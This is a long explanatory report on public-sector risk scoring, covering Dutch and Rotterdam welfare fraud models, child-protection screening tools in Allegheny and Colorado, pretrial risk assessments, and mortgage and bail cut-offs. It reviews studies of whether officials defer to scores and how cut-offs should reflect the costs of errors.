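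Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the nearly 93,000 applications that the model selected, about 26,000 of them for childcare and the rest for rent. The strict rules and unanswered letters helped to produce this figure, so it does not by itself show that the model was accurate. In a sample of 100 childcare claims that staff had stopped after the model selected them, Dienst Toeslagen found that staff had written to 92 of the parents, received no complete reply from 88 and sent a reminder to six. Under some procedures, staff stopped the benefit when they sent the reminder, although the law required them to wait until its deadline had passed.

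The same study tested whether officials treated people more harshly because the model had selected them. Staff who had not worked on the model's cases compared 1,200 of them with 1,200 that the service had selected in other ways, and two outside professors checked the design and results. For childcare, the comparison cases came from a procedure called "High Benefit, High Risk", which selected claims above a certain amount. Outcomes were similar in the two groups. When a parent had not replied in full, officials sent a reminder in 32 per cent of the model's cases and 7 per cent of the others. Officials were also somewhat more likely to mark the model's cases for a manual check of every later change (39 per cent against 31), but these checks seldom led to new demands for evidence.

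These results are evidence against the idea that the score itself made officials harsh. The label "high risk" could still have done so, because both groups had it. The study also did not compare these groups with ordinary applications, and its comparison group for rent benefit proved unsuitable because the service had often checked those people shortly before.

The official label closest to an accusation of fraud was "intent or gross negligence", which could bar a parent from a personal repayment plan. The service gave it to 3,085 of the childcare applicants whom the model had selected, or 12 per cent, and to fewer than 1 per cent of the rent benefit applicants. In some periods, a debt above a certain size was enough for a parent to get the label, even if no official had asked what she intended, which probably explains the gap. Amnesty International puts that threshold at €3,000 for parents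 whom officials had already labelled as fraudsters. The size of a debt depends mostly on how much benefit the family received, so poorer families, who received more, were at greater risk of getting the label.

Accounts of the scandal differ on what happened to payments during the review. Amnesty International says that selection immediately led to a suspension of payments. Dienst Toeslagen says that this was true of new applications, but that people who had asked to change an existing benefit kept receiving the old amount.

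Officials also used the scores more widely than the government first said. The minister's letter of December 2021 described them only as a way to choose applications for review. In April 2022 the Dutch government corrected this, telling parliament that officials had also added scores to other investigations, including some into suspected organised abuse. The accountancy firm PwC concluded in 2023 that this wider use had not directly led to cuts in benefits.

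The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021, and the government promised wrongly accused parents at least €30,000 each. Computable reported that the data protection authority fined the tax authorities €2.75 million over their handling of nationality data. The model was only part of what went wrong, since officials also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare provider. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, about 5,500 are also recognized victims of the scandal.

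### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam used a model to choose which of its about 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes how journalists obtained and examined the model. The model scored each recipient using 315 pieces of information, and the city ranked everyone by score. The city referred people in the top 10 per cent for investigation, and investigated about 1,000 of them in an average year.

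This meant a check of bank statements for some people and a home visit for others. WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) describes investigators going through a mother's laundry, counting toothbrushes and asking her intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint about them.

The score was a weak reason for such a visit. The city's own evaluation found that the model was only 50 per cent better at finding fraud than picking people at random. If random checks found problems in 20 cases out of 100, checks chosen by the model would find them in about 30. The city had trained the model on 12,707 past investigations, half of which had found a breach of the rules, and the data did not separate honest mistakes from deliberate fraud. Being young raised a person's score more than anything else, but the data included only 52 people under 27, compared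 with about 880 in a representative sample. An investigator who saw only a number between 0 and 1 could not have known about these weaknesses.

Rotterdam publicly said that the model estimated the risk of fraud and did not detect it, according to *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet*, a set of parliamentary questions and answers (Bouchallikh, Bromet and Knops, 2021). The city said that it invited recipients to an interview based on that estimate, and only then assessed whether their benefit was lawful. But *gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that recipients had no good way of seeing what part the algorithm had played in the invitation. Gemeente Rotterdam told its councillors that it had last used the model in 2021 and that by 2023 it had also paused work on a replacement.

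Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system, called Smart Check, to screen new welfare applications. According to the Pulitzer Center, its documentation describes a model that would determine who "might have submitted an incorrect application". This wording expresses uncertainty and describes the application rather than the applicant's honesty. The city tried the model on real applications in 2023 and then dropped it, so nobody knows whether caseworkers would have kept using this wording after several years.

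### British housing benefit and South African grants

About two-thirds of the housing benefit claims that a DWP system marked as high risk over three years were legitimate, according to figures that Big Brother Watch obtained and the *Guardian* published in 2024. More than 200,000 people with legitimate claims had faced a review. The flags were still right more often than those in the invented example, where 22 per cent were right.

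South Africa's dispute, like Robodebt, concerns a match. The Social Relief of Distress grant is for working-age adults with almost no income, and the government automatically checks applicants against bank records and official databases. The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in court, arguing that the bank check counted any deposit as income, even a loan or a gift from a relative, and that applicants who appealed could not submit new evidence. The High Court in Pretoria ruled in their favour in January 2025, and the government sought to appeal.

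The bank deposit and the annual income on the Australian tax return were both real, but the two governments treated these accurate records as proof of something the records did not measure. Allowing the applicant to explain the deposit might have corrected this error, but adding a probability to the output would not have.

### What a better display could have prevented

When MiDAS accused people without human review, the claimant was the only reader, so no change to an official's screen could have helped. A letter that named the employer and the week in question might have drawn more replies. After settling a federal lawsuit in 2017, the agency promised clearer forms. The other changes were procedural. The agency would give itself an opportunity to confirm the wages that claimants entered, and would continue to delay collection while an appeal was pending, according to the Michigan Unemployment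 Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). The delay probably protects people more than any wording could, because a false finding does much less damage if the agency cannot yet take the money.

Robodebt could have reported a range instead of an exact debt. The tax record in the example above is compatible with both no debt and a large one, and an official who saw that would have known to ask for payslips. But this assumes that the people in charge had misunderstood the figures. If they knew the scheme was unlawful and went ahead anyway, they would have learned little from seeing a range.

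In the Dutch case, if officials had seen why the model selected an application, they could have asked about that point instead of demanding proof of everything. They would also have seen that nationality was one of the reasons, and someone might have objected sooner. But a small gap could still have cost a family its whole benefit, and large debts would still have been labeled automatically. The service treated claims it had selected simply for their size in a similar way, which suggests that these rules caused most of the harm.

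A different display had the best chance of helping in Rotterdam, because investigators there had some choice about how to proceed. It could fairly have described someone near the top of the list as "1.5 times as likely as a random recipient to have broken a rule, possibly by mistake." That is a good reason to ask for a bank statement but a poor reason to search someone's laundry. However, the city had already told the public that its model only estimated risk, and this did not prevent the home visits. Limiting what investigators could do before they had other evidence would have protected recipients whether or not anyone read the wording.

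## Whether officials follow risk scores in child protection and the courts

Better wording on a screen can change a decision only if the official pays attention to the score. In studies of American child protection offices and criminal courts, most officials changed only a small share of their decisions when they had a score, and some hardly used the scores at all. These studies mostly compared decisions made with and without a score. Staff at some of the welfare agencies in the last section readily acted on matches and flags, but that deference may not be typical.

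### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score to sort reports about children since August 2016. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, from the county's Department of Human Services, describes the software as the first of its kind in child welfare. A call screener either "screens in" a report, which sends an investigator to the family, or screens it out. State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse as the statute defines it, so the score can affect only the remaining reports, which allege neglect.

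*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) describes how the screener reads the report, looks at the family's records and then runs the tool. For each child in the household, a model uses past child welfare reports, court and jail records and other county data to estimate the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. The software turns these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the screener only the highest score in the household.

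The county's public page describes the score as "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm", but the model predicts a court's decision.

Screeners sometimes see a label instead of a number. According to an April 2024 research summary from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" if the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, and "low-risk protocol" if the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven. The software also preselects a decision to screen in families with the high-risk label and screen out those with the low-risk label. Supervisors can override this choice and regularly do. Screening out a family with the high-risk label requires a supervisor's explicit approval, but according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, screening in a family with the low-risk label does not.

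Neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. A high score can therefore lead to an investigation, but it cannot directly influence what the investigator concludes after talking to the parents. This protects families from having the score treated as a finding, even if the screener misunderstood it.

The tool changed which families the county investigated. Screeners still screened in about 45 per cent of all reports, but among reports the model placed in its top group, the share rose from 58 per cent before the tool to 71 per cent afterwards. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that the tool raised investigation rates mainly at the highest scores. Reports with those scores usually get the label and the preset choice as well, so the increase does not show how much weight screeners gave to the score itself. Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, two of the study's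 three authors, built the tool under contract to the county.

The county's summary also describes interviews in which some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They did not know which data it used, and some ran it again with slightly different details to try to find out. An official can follow a score without believing it, and clearer wording would do little to prevent that.

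### When the tool showed the wrong score

Soon after the county introduced the tool, a software fault caused some screeners to see the wrong score. Database queries returned zeros for information that did exist, so the model calculated scores from incomplete histories. This accident is unusually valuable as evidence because researchers could not ethically show child protection workers false scores on purpose.

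*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the ones they should have seen, using 11,802 reports where screeners were free to decide whether to investigate. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent an investigator in almost 60 per cent of cases where the correct score was higher, and in about 30 per cent of the others. If they had simply followed the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. The investigations tended to support their decisions, as the county went on to provide services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores in this range were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

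Screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated families whose scores were too high about as often as families whose scores were correct. This is possibly because an alarming detail in a phone call can contradict a low score, while a high score is hard to disprove from a desk.

At that time the top label was "mandatory screen-in", although supervisors could overrule it. The county investigated 66 per cent of all cases with this label and 57 per cent of those that had received it by mistake because of the fault. The 66 per cent includes the mistaken labels, so the gap between correct and mistaken labels must exceed nine percentage points. Screeners were therefore responding to something other than the label. Even so, the county investigated most of the wrongly labelled cases, and De-Arteaga and colleagues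 could not measure how many of these it would have investigated without the label. Most of the errors were small, so many of the families probably had fairly high correct scores.

The screeners were unusually well placed to catch mistakes because they could still open the original records, which were correct, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started the job later would do as well. They also note that the tool gave no reasons for its scores. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or screeners might have trusted the list and stopped checking the records. Alexandra Chouldechova, one of the three researchers, had earlier co-written an account of how the tool was developed and checked for fairness.

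### Better decisions without higher compliance

Some Colorado counties use similar tools developed with them by the Centre for Social Data Analytics in Auckland, which Vaithianathan co-directs. In these counties, a small team of social workers discusses each report and decides together. The score again runs from 1 to 20 and predicts removal from home within two years, but the model has no information about the current allegation. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse could score 1, and the law would still require an investigation.

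*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in one of these counties, which the Allegheny summary identifies as Larimer. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. A computer randomly assigned each household to a group whose scores teams could see or a group whose scores they could not, and the household stayed in that group if someone reported it again. Teams did not have to look at the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

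Teams that had the score did not investigate more families than teams without it, or more of the high-scoring families. Both groups were about as likely to investigate a child with a low score as one with a high score, so the tool failed on a simple measure of compliance.

Children nevertheless seem to have been safer. Hospital admissions involving an injury were 21 per cent lower among children whose scores the teams could see, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. This evidence is suggestive, since chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100 if the tool had no effect (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit was also 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six components before the trial, but not this way of combining them.

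The researchers think the score helped by summarising the family's history, so the team could concentrate on what had changed. Consistent with this, notes from discussions with a score were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new" or "prior". Teams with the score also seem to have made better decisions. The children they screened out had less serious hospital records afterwards, and investigators found injuries more often among the children they screened in. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes.

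A low score may also have reassured some teams. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than a non-Black child with a similar score. With the tool, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. This result is tentative because only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children.

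The trial cannot show that the value of the score mattered. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that seeing any score might have reminded teams to think about the family's history. If so, a reminder with no number could have had a similar effect.

The Auckland centre built the tool and handled the random assignment. Grimon and Mills had to adjust their calculations for the number of siblings because of a coding error there. The trial is also part of a wider research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead. However, the main results come from hospital records, which the centre did not produce.

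### What the teams said about the number

Trials record officials' decisions but seldom their discussions of the score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly given some teams access to the score. None of the researchers had helped to develop the tool.

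Teams with access to the scores discussed each report before opening its score. When the score supported their decision, they noted this and moved on, and nobody in the transcripts questioned it. They tended to find mid-range scores useless. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant.

When the score contradicted the workers, they usually explained why they thought it was wrong. They argued that it gave too much weight to old reports or to alcohol, or that it missed facts such as a family already having a social worker. In one case with a score of 19, the team screened the report out after a worker noted that the child had food and soap and had made it home from school. Some of these objections were sound, since the model had no information about the current report. Others were guesses. Workers often assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the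 score, but the model did not use criminal records.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but a score of 16 led a worker to ask the others to reconsider some unexplained cuts. In the other, a child with a score of 20 already had an open report, and a worker asked the colleagues handling it to make sure somebody spoke to the family. The two cases came from fewer than 207 decisions, since some teams could not see a score. A statistical test also showed no clear relationship between scores and decisions (p = 0.72).

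In both cases, people sensibly took the score as a reason to look again at facts they already had, and nobody treated it as proof of abuse.

The screen also showed a percentage, the share of children with that score whom a court or agency later placed outside the home. Workers discussed only the score from 1 to 20. Grimon and Mills saw the same thing in Larimer County's notes, although the percentage was on the screen there too. It would have been informative:

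| Score | Chance of removal within two years, Douglas County | Chance of removal within two years, Larimer County |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 5% | under 0.5% |
| 8 | under 5% | not reported |
| 15 | not reported | 14% |
| 20 | 35% | 48% |

In both counties, most children who scored 20 out of 20 stayed at home, although that score sounds close to certain. The same score also meant quite different things in the two counties. Even an accurate percentage may go unused. Eiermann and colleagues saw no Douglas County team agree to look again at cases above a set percentage, such as 10 per cent. They suggest that the score was more prominent on the screen, or that the percentages differed too little in the middle of the scale to seem useful.

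These meetings took place soon after the county introduced the tool, and the workers knew researchers were recording them. A larger trial in the same county, by three of the same researchers, found a slightly stronger effect. Eiermann and colleagues report that workers with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones.

### An effect that faded

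A new tool may influence officials more than an old one. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar score in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score at morning meetings but not in the afternoon. Using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, the paper reports that the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families, but no more high-risk ones. The effects were small and weakened over time, even though teams came to consult the tool more often. Workers may have learned to anticipate the score, or they may have kept checking it without letting it influence them.

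This evidence is weaker than you would expect from the number of records. The main calculations use only 6,845 of them. Haim and Vaithianathan concede that unreliable timestamps made it impossible to compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool arrived, although they present the study as that comparison. The study largely compares mornings with afternoons, which differed in other ways. After the tool arrived, teams investigated 48 per cent of morning cases and 37 per cent of afternoon ones, although the average score was the same. That difference is in the opposite direction from the reported effect. Vaithianathan's centre develops these tools, but a developer would be unlikely to hope for small and fading effects.

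### Judges and the Public Safety Assessment

Judges in dozens of American jurisdictions receive the Public Safety Assessment when they decide what should happen to someone after an arrest. It uses the person's age and criminal history to produce scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, along with a yes-or-no flag for violence. A local formula then turns these into a recommendation, such as release without cash bail, which the judge may ignore.

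Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, tested the assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the assessment only if the case number was even. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge released 705 of 948 people (74 per cent) without cash bail when there was a printout, and 705 of 943 (75 per cent) when there was none. Imai and colleagues concluded from these preliminary data that the assessment had little overall effect.

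Some individual decisions changed even though the totals were nearly identical. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used slightly updated data from the same trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and found that the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it. The judge became a little more lenient where the assessment favoured release and a little stricter where it favoured bail, and the two changes cancelled out.

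*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. In that trial, judges made this decision from paper files, with no hearing and no input from the defendant or any lawyer. The table gives the share of all cases in each trial. "Release" means release without cash bail.

| Recommendation and decision | Wisconsin, not shown | Wisconsin, shown | Utah, not shown | Utah, shown |
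|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, judge released | 54.1% | 57.3% | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release recommended, judge set cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Release not recommended, judge released | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Release not recommended, judge set cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% | 29.0% | 30.3% |
| Judge and recommendation agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |

When judges could see the assessment, their agreement with it rose by about six percentage points in both Wisconsin and Utah, although from very different starting levels. In Wisconsin the assessment was usually harsher than the judge when they disagreed, while in Utah the judges were much harsher than the assessment. When the assessment recommended release, Utah judges still set cash bail in 72 per cent of cases if they could see the recommendation and 80 per cent if they could not. These judges had little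 other information, so a lack of it does not by itself make officials defer.

Judges who disregard a recommendation are not necessarily making a mistake. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendations did not make the Wisconsin judge any better at telling who would miss court or be arrested again. Automatically following every recommendation would generally have done worse than the judge, because it would have meant setting cash bail for more people who would not have missed court or been arrested again. The Wisconsin trial covered only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out, so these findings have a narrow basis. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid to develop the assessment, also helped fund the trials.

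### Kentucky, Virginia and selective use

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examines the effects of a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly, and these changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. In a study of race and bail, Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges departed from recommendations more often for some defendants than for others.

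Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where the scores had a clearer influence. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no firm evidence that this reduced reoffending. This was partly because judges were often lenient towards young defendants, who tend to get high scores because young people reoffend more. Many judges consider young people less to blame for their crimes. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the Virginia study found no evidence of an effect on racial disparities.

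These judges may have understood the scores. A sentence has purposes besides preventing further crime, and explaining the probability better would not settle how much punishment a 19-year-old deserves.

The sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed American judges about pretrial risk scores and found that they relied on the scores in some cases and set them aside in others. This selective use can be good judgement if the judge has information the model lacks, but it can also be a way to justify a decision the judge has already made. A judge who mentions the score only when it supports detention makes the decision look more objective, even though the score has not changed it. Records of how often judges' decisions match the scores cannot distinguish between these two kinds of use.

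### What makes officials more likely to follow a score

The clearest protection against a wrong score is independent information that the official can use. Allegheny's screeners had the phone call and the original records, and Douglas County's teams had often reached a view before they saw the score. The Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefit claims could not see why the model had selected a family, and often had only an incomplete reply from the parents. Officials with little information in their files may still resist a recommendation if they have firm habits of their own, as happened in Utah.

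Time pressure probably also makes officials more likely to follow risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research, much of it on pilots and medical staff, in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely more on automated advice. Douglas County's teams spent about 12 minutes on an average report and up to 40 on a hard one. Allegheny County's intake office makes more than 80 decisions a day. None of the field studies varied the time available, so they don't measure how many more people would defer if they had only two minutes.

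In a group discussion, an official who doubts the score can find colleagues who agree, and anyone who wants to follow it has to explain why. Grimon and Mills found that the tool reduced disparities between groups of children more when larger teams used it. But judges decide alone, and they deferred to scores hardly more than the social workers did, so discussion cannot be the only thing that limits deference.

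Fear of blame may push officials towards intervening more than towards holding back. If a screener dismisses a report with a score of 20 and the child is later hurt, there will be a record that the screener ignored a warning. An unnecessary investigation is much less likely to end a career. Both of the decisions that changed in Douglas County moved towards more intervention, and one team there worried that a supervisor would overturn its choice "because of the score". The pattern is not universal, since Haim and Vaithianathan found that the score mainly reduced investigations of low-risk families. A low score might protect an official who wants to close a case.

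An agency can also make it harder for staff to disagree with a score by preselecting the decision or requiring a supervisor's approval. Allegheny County wrongly labelled some families "mandatory" and applied an approval rule to them, and it investigated most of them. Douglas County had no such rule, and its teams almost never changed their minds. The counties differ in too many ways for this to be a fair test, but the comparison fits a dilemma that Haim and Vaithianathan describe. Staff may stop using a score if it is optional, but agencies need a stronger rule to enforce it. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest presuming that a high-scoring report needs investigation unless the team gives reasons against it. This might keep officials from ignoring a useful score, but it would also make a wrong score harder to reject.

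## Cut-offs, recommendations and the point at which a score becomes the decision

An agency that acts on a risk score has to choose a cut-off. The model's probabilities, even if perfect, are not enough to determine the right cut-off, because it also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The cost rule

Suppose an official is thinking of acting against a claimant whose payment is wrong with probability p. If she acts and the payment was right, she has made a false positive, which costs C_FP. If she does nothing and the payment was wrong, she has made a false negative, which costs C_FN. Correct decisions cost nothing in this simplified version. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × C_FP and doing nothing costs p × C_FN, so acting is cheaper when

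p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) derive the same rule in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* for a judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial. Only the ratio between the two harms matters, so nobody has to express them in money.

An agency could respond to a claimant's calibrated score of 35 per cent by asking her for documents or by stopping her payments. An unnecessary request wastes an hour of her time, while failing to ask may let a wrong payment run for years, so these errors might be weighted 1 and 9. Stopping a correct payment could leave her unable to pay the rent. Failing to stop a wrong one matters much less, because the agency can still ask for documents and recover the money later, so these errors might be weighted 9 and 1.

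| Action | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of failing to act | Cut-off | Average cost of acting at 35% | Average cost of not acting at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for documents | 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.65 | 3.15 |
| Stop payments | 9 | 1 | 90% | 5.85 | 0.35 |

The agency should therefore ask for documents and keep paying. The same applies to the flagged group in the earlier example of 100,000 claimants, 22 per cent of whom were receiving the wrong amount.

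An official cannot tell from a single flag whether to send someone a letter or stop their payments. Suppose an agency sets its flag at 10 per cent because it wants to know whom to write to. A year later, another team starts stopping payments to everyone with a flag. The agency now has a 10 per cent cut-off for stopping payments, which makes sense only if missing one wrong payment is as bad as cutting off nine people who were entitled to their money. That is a serious policy choice, but it exists only as a software setting that staff chose with letters in mind. Rotterdam similarly used one ranking to pick people for both bank-statement checks and home visits.

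An agency could avoid this by setting a separate cut-off for each action and publishing the costs it assumed. It would need actual probabilities, since a rank such as "top 7 per cent" cannot go into the formula. It would also have to include costs to other people. An agency that considers only its own budget will count a missed overpayment but not a family's missed rent, and will set its cut-offs too low.

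The agency would do better to ask a claimant for her documents first, even if her score is above the 90 per cent cut-off. A score is not a finding, and the documents might settle the matter with little effort.

### How 620 became a dividing line

Lenders sometimes keep using a cut-off long after its purpose has changed. For about 30 years, many American mortgage lenders have treated 620 as a dividing line on the FICO score, a credit score on which a higher number means a lower risk of default. In *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman trace the number to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy the most American mortgages.

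Fannie Mae reported in 1995 that borrowers with scores of 620 or less were a very small share of the total but accounted for about half of eventual defaults. Most of these borrowers could still have repaid. If they made up 5 per cent of all borrowers, for instance, and 2 per cent of all borrowers defaulted, four out of five people with low scores would have repaid.

Freddie Mac wrote to lenders in the same year, asking for a basic review of borrowers who scored above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. These cut-offs determined how closely lenders should look, and Fannie Mae stressed two years later that it had no minimum score. But Freddie Mac also told lenders that, unless there were extenuating circumstances, a score below 620 was "a strong indication that the borrower does not show sufficient willingness to repay". That wording treated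 a statistic about a group as a judgement of the borrower's character.

The cut-off then spread through software, as most lenders used programs from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac that took in an application and returned a recommendation such as "approve" or "refer". The programs calculated risk on a smooth scale, but they also had special rules for certain scores, so a borrower with 619 was noticeably more likely to get "refer" than a nearly identical borrower with 620. "Refer" only meant that a person should examine the application, but "approve" usually ended the process.

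Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, studied more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006 that lenders had sold to investors. Among loans for which the borrower had supplied little documentation, more than twice as many had credit scores just above 620 as just below. Despite their slightly better scores, the borrowers just above 620 had a default rate within two years that was 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher, against an average of 5 per cent. Keys and colleagues argued that investors bought loans above 620 more readily, so lenders expected to pass on the risk and checked these borrowers less carefully.

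Bubb and Kaufman studied loans from 2003 to 2007, including some that lenders had kept. Among loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at a score of 620, from a base of 23.2 per cent, while the share of loans that lenders sold did not rise. Loans too large for the two companies showed much the same pattern, with 1,530 borrowers at 619 and 3,238 at 620. Bubb and Kaufman concluded that lenders had relaxed their checks because they were following the guidelines and the software. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, responded with further evidence that selling loans did weaken the screening of riskier borrowers with little documentation.

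Both sides agree that lenders checked borrowers less above 620, though they disagree about why. Lenders treated passing the cut-off as a verdict in the borrower's favour, and so approved people whom a closer look would have stopped. A cut-off can therefore lead officials to stop scrutinising people who are not flagged, although most worries about risk scores concern those who are.

Bubb and Kaufman still think a cut-off can be sensible, because a detailed check has a fixed cost. If a check costs 1 per cent of the loan and identifies one in five of the borrowers who would default without repaying anything, it is worth doing only when the chance of default is above 5 per cent. They doubt that 620 was ideal for everyone, since the best cut-off would depend on the rest of the application.

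Fannie Mae introduced minimum scores in 2008. According to its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025), the minimum in its software was 620 until November 2025, when the company replaced it with a standard based on the program's wider assessment of credit risk. Freddie Mac had made a similar change earlier that year, as WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025) reported. While the minimum was in force, a score below 620 was a reason to reject an application, whereas lenders had earlier been told to read such applications carefully.

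### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Officials often encounter a cut-off as a recommendation, which can change what they do even if it adds no information about the case. This effect is usually hard to isolate because most agencies introduce a score and a recommendation together. Kentucky introduced them at different times, and *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses that gap to study the effect of the recommendation separately.

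After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer would telephone a judge, who decided within minutes whether the defendant had to put up money to leave jail. The officer could tell the judge the defendant's risk level, which came from a checklist worth up to 24 points. Scores of 0 to 5 were "low", 6 to 13 "moderate" and 14 or more "high". In June 2011 a new law left the checklist unchanged but recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed only had to give a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

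The recommendation seems to have done more than inform judges, since they could already hear the risk level on which it was based. In about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent. There was no similar increase for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation.

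Albright also compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. Before the law, defendants scoring just under 14 were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those scoring just over. Judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" for the lower-scoring group, and fewer defendants in that group had an earlier felony conviction. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is large for a group in which judges had been lenient in only about 16 per cent of cases.

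But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, so part of the effect could have come from judges hearing the level for the first time. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80 per cent of cases, and that the recommendation alone accounted for 4.6 to 6.2 of the percentage points, a 30 to 40 per cent increase in leniency for defendants near the cut-off.

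As a second check, Albright looked at people facing minor charges who had no points at all. Judges could see without a checklist that these people were low risk, but their chance of avoiding money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. This is good evidence that the recommendation had an effect of its own, although the data cover less than three months before the law.

Megan Stevenson's study of the same law, covered in the last section, found only a small rise in the number of people released. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration. These results are compatible with Albright's, which concern the conditions judges set rather than who left jail. Perhaps many of the defendants who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway.

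About 90 per cent of cases fell below the legislature's cut-off of 14 points and so got the lenient recommendation, while judges had previously been lenient in only 32 per cent. Albright calculates that the state would have had to set the cut-off below 4 points to keep leniency at its existing level. It could also have made judges harsher by setting the cut-off at 2. All three cut-offs would have used the same predictions, and a judge on the telephone could not have told from the recommendation alone that legislators had chosen between them.

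Albright's preferred explanation is that recommendations shield judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state recommended it. Officials can also be blamed when a decision departs from the assessment. After a man freed on low bail in Milwaukee committed a lethal crime, critics of the district attorney complained that the bail had not matched the risk assessment. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* also supports this explanation. It finds that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon went back to normal. The rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed.

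Kentucky's judges may also have followed the recommendation simply because it was in a statute. A judge can defer to the legislature's stated wishes without fearing blame or putting too much trust in a checklist. A recommendation from a software company might have had less effect.

### When it costs more to disagree

McLaughlin and Spiess turn the idea of blame into a mathematical model. It has four steps:

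1. A designer chooses a rule that turns the algorithm's information into a recommendation either to act or not to act.
2. A case arrives. The official sees the recommendation, along with private information that the algorithm lacks, such as how a defendant answered questions in court.
3. The official estimates the probability of a bad outcome and makes a decision.
4. The outcome becomes known. A mistake costs the official what it costs society, plus an extra personal cost, D, if the mistake went against the recommendation.

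The extra cost moves the official's cut-off. Without it, she acts when the probability is above C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN). When the system recommends acting, ignoring it could cost her C_FN + D, so she now acts above

C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN + D)

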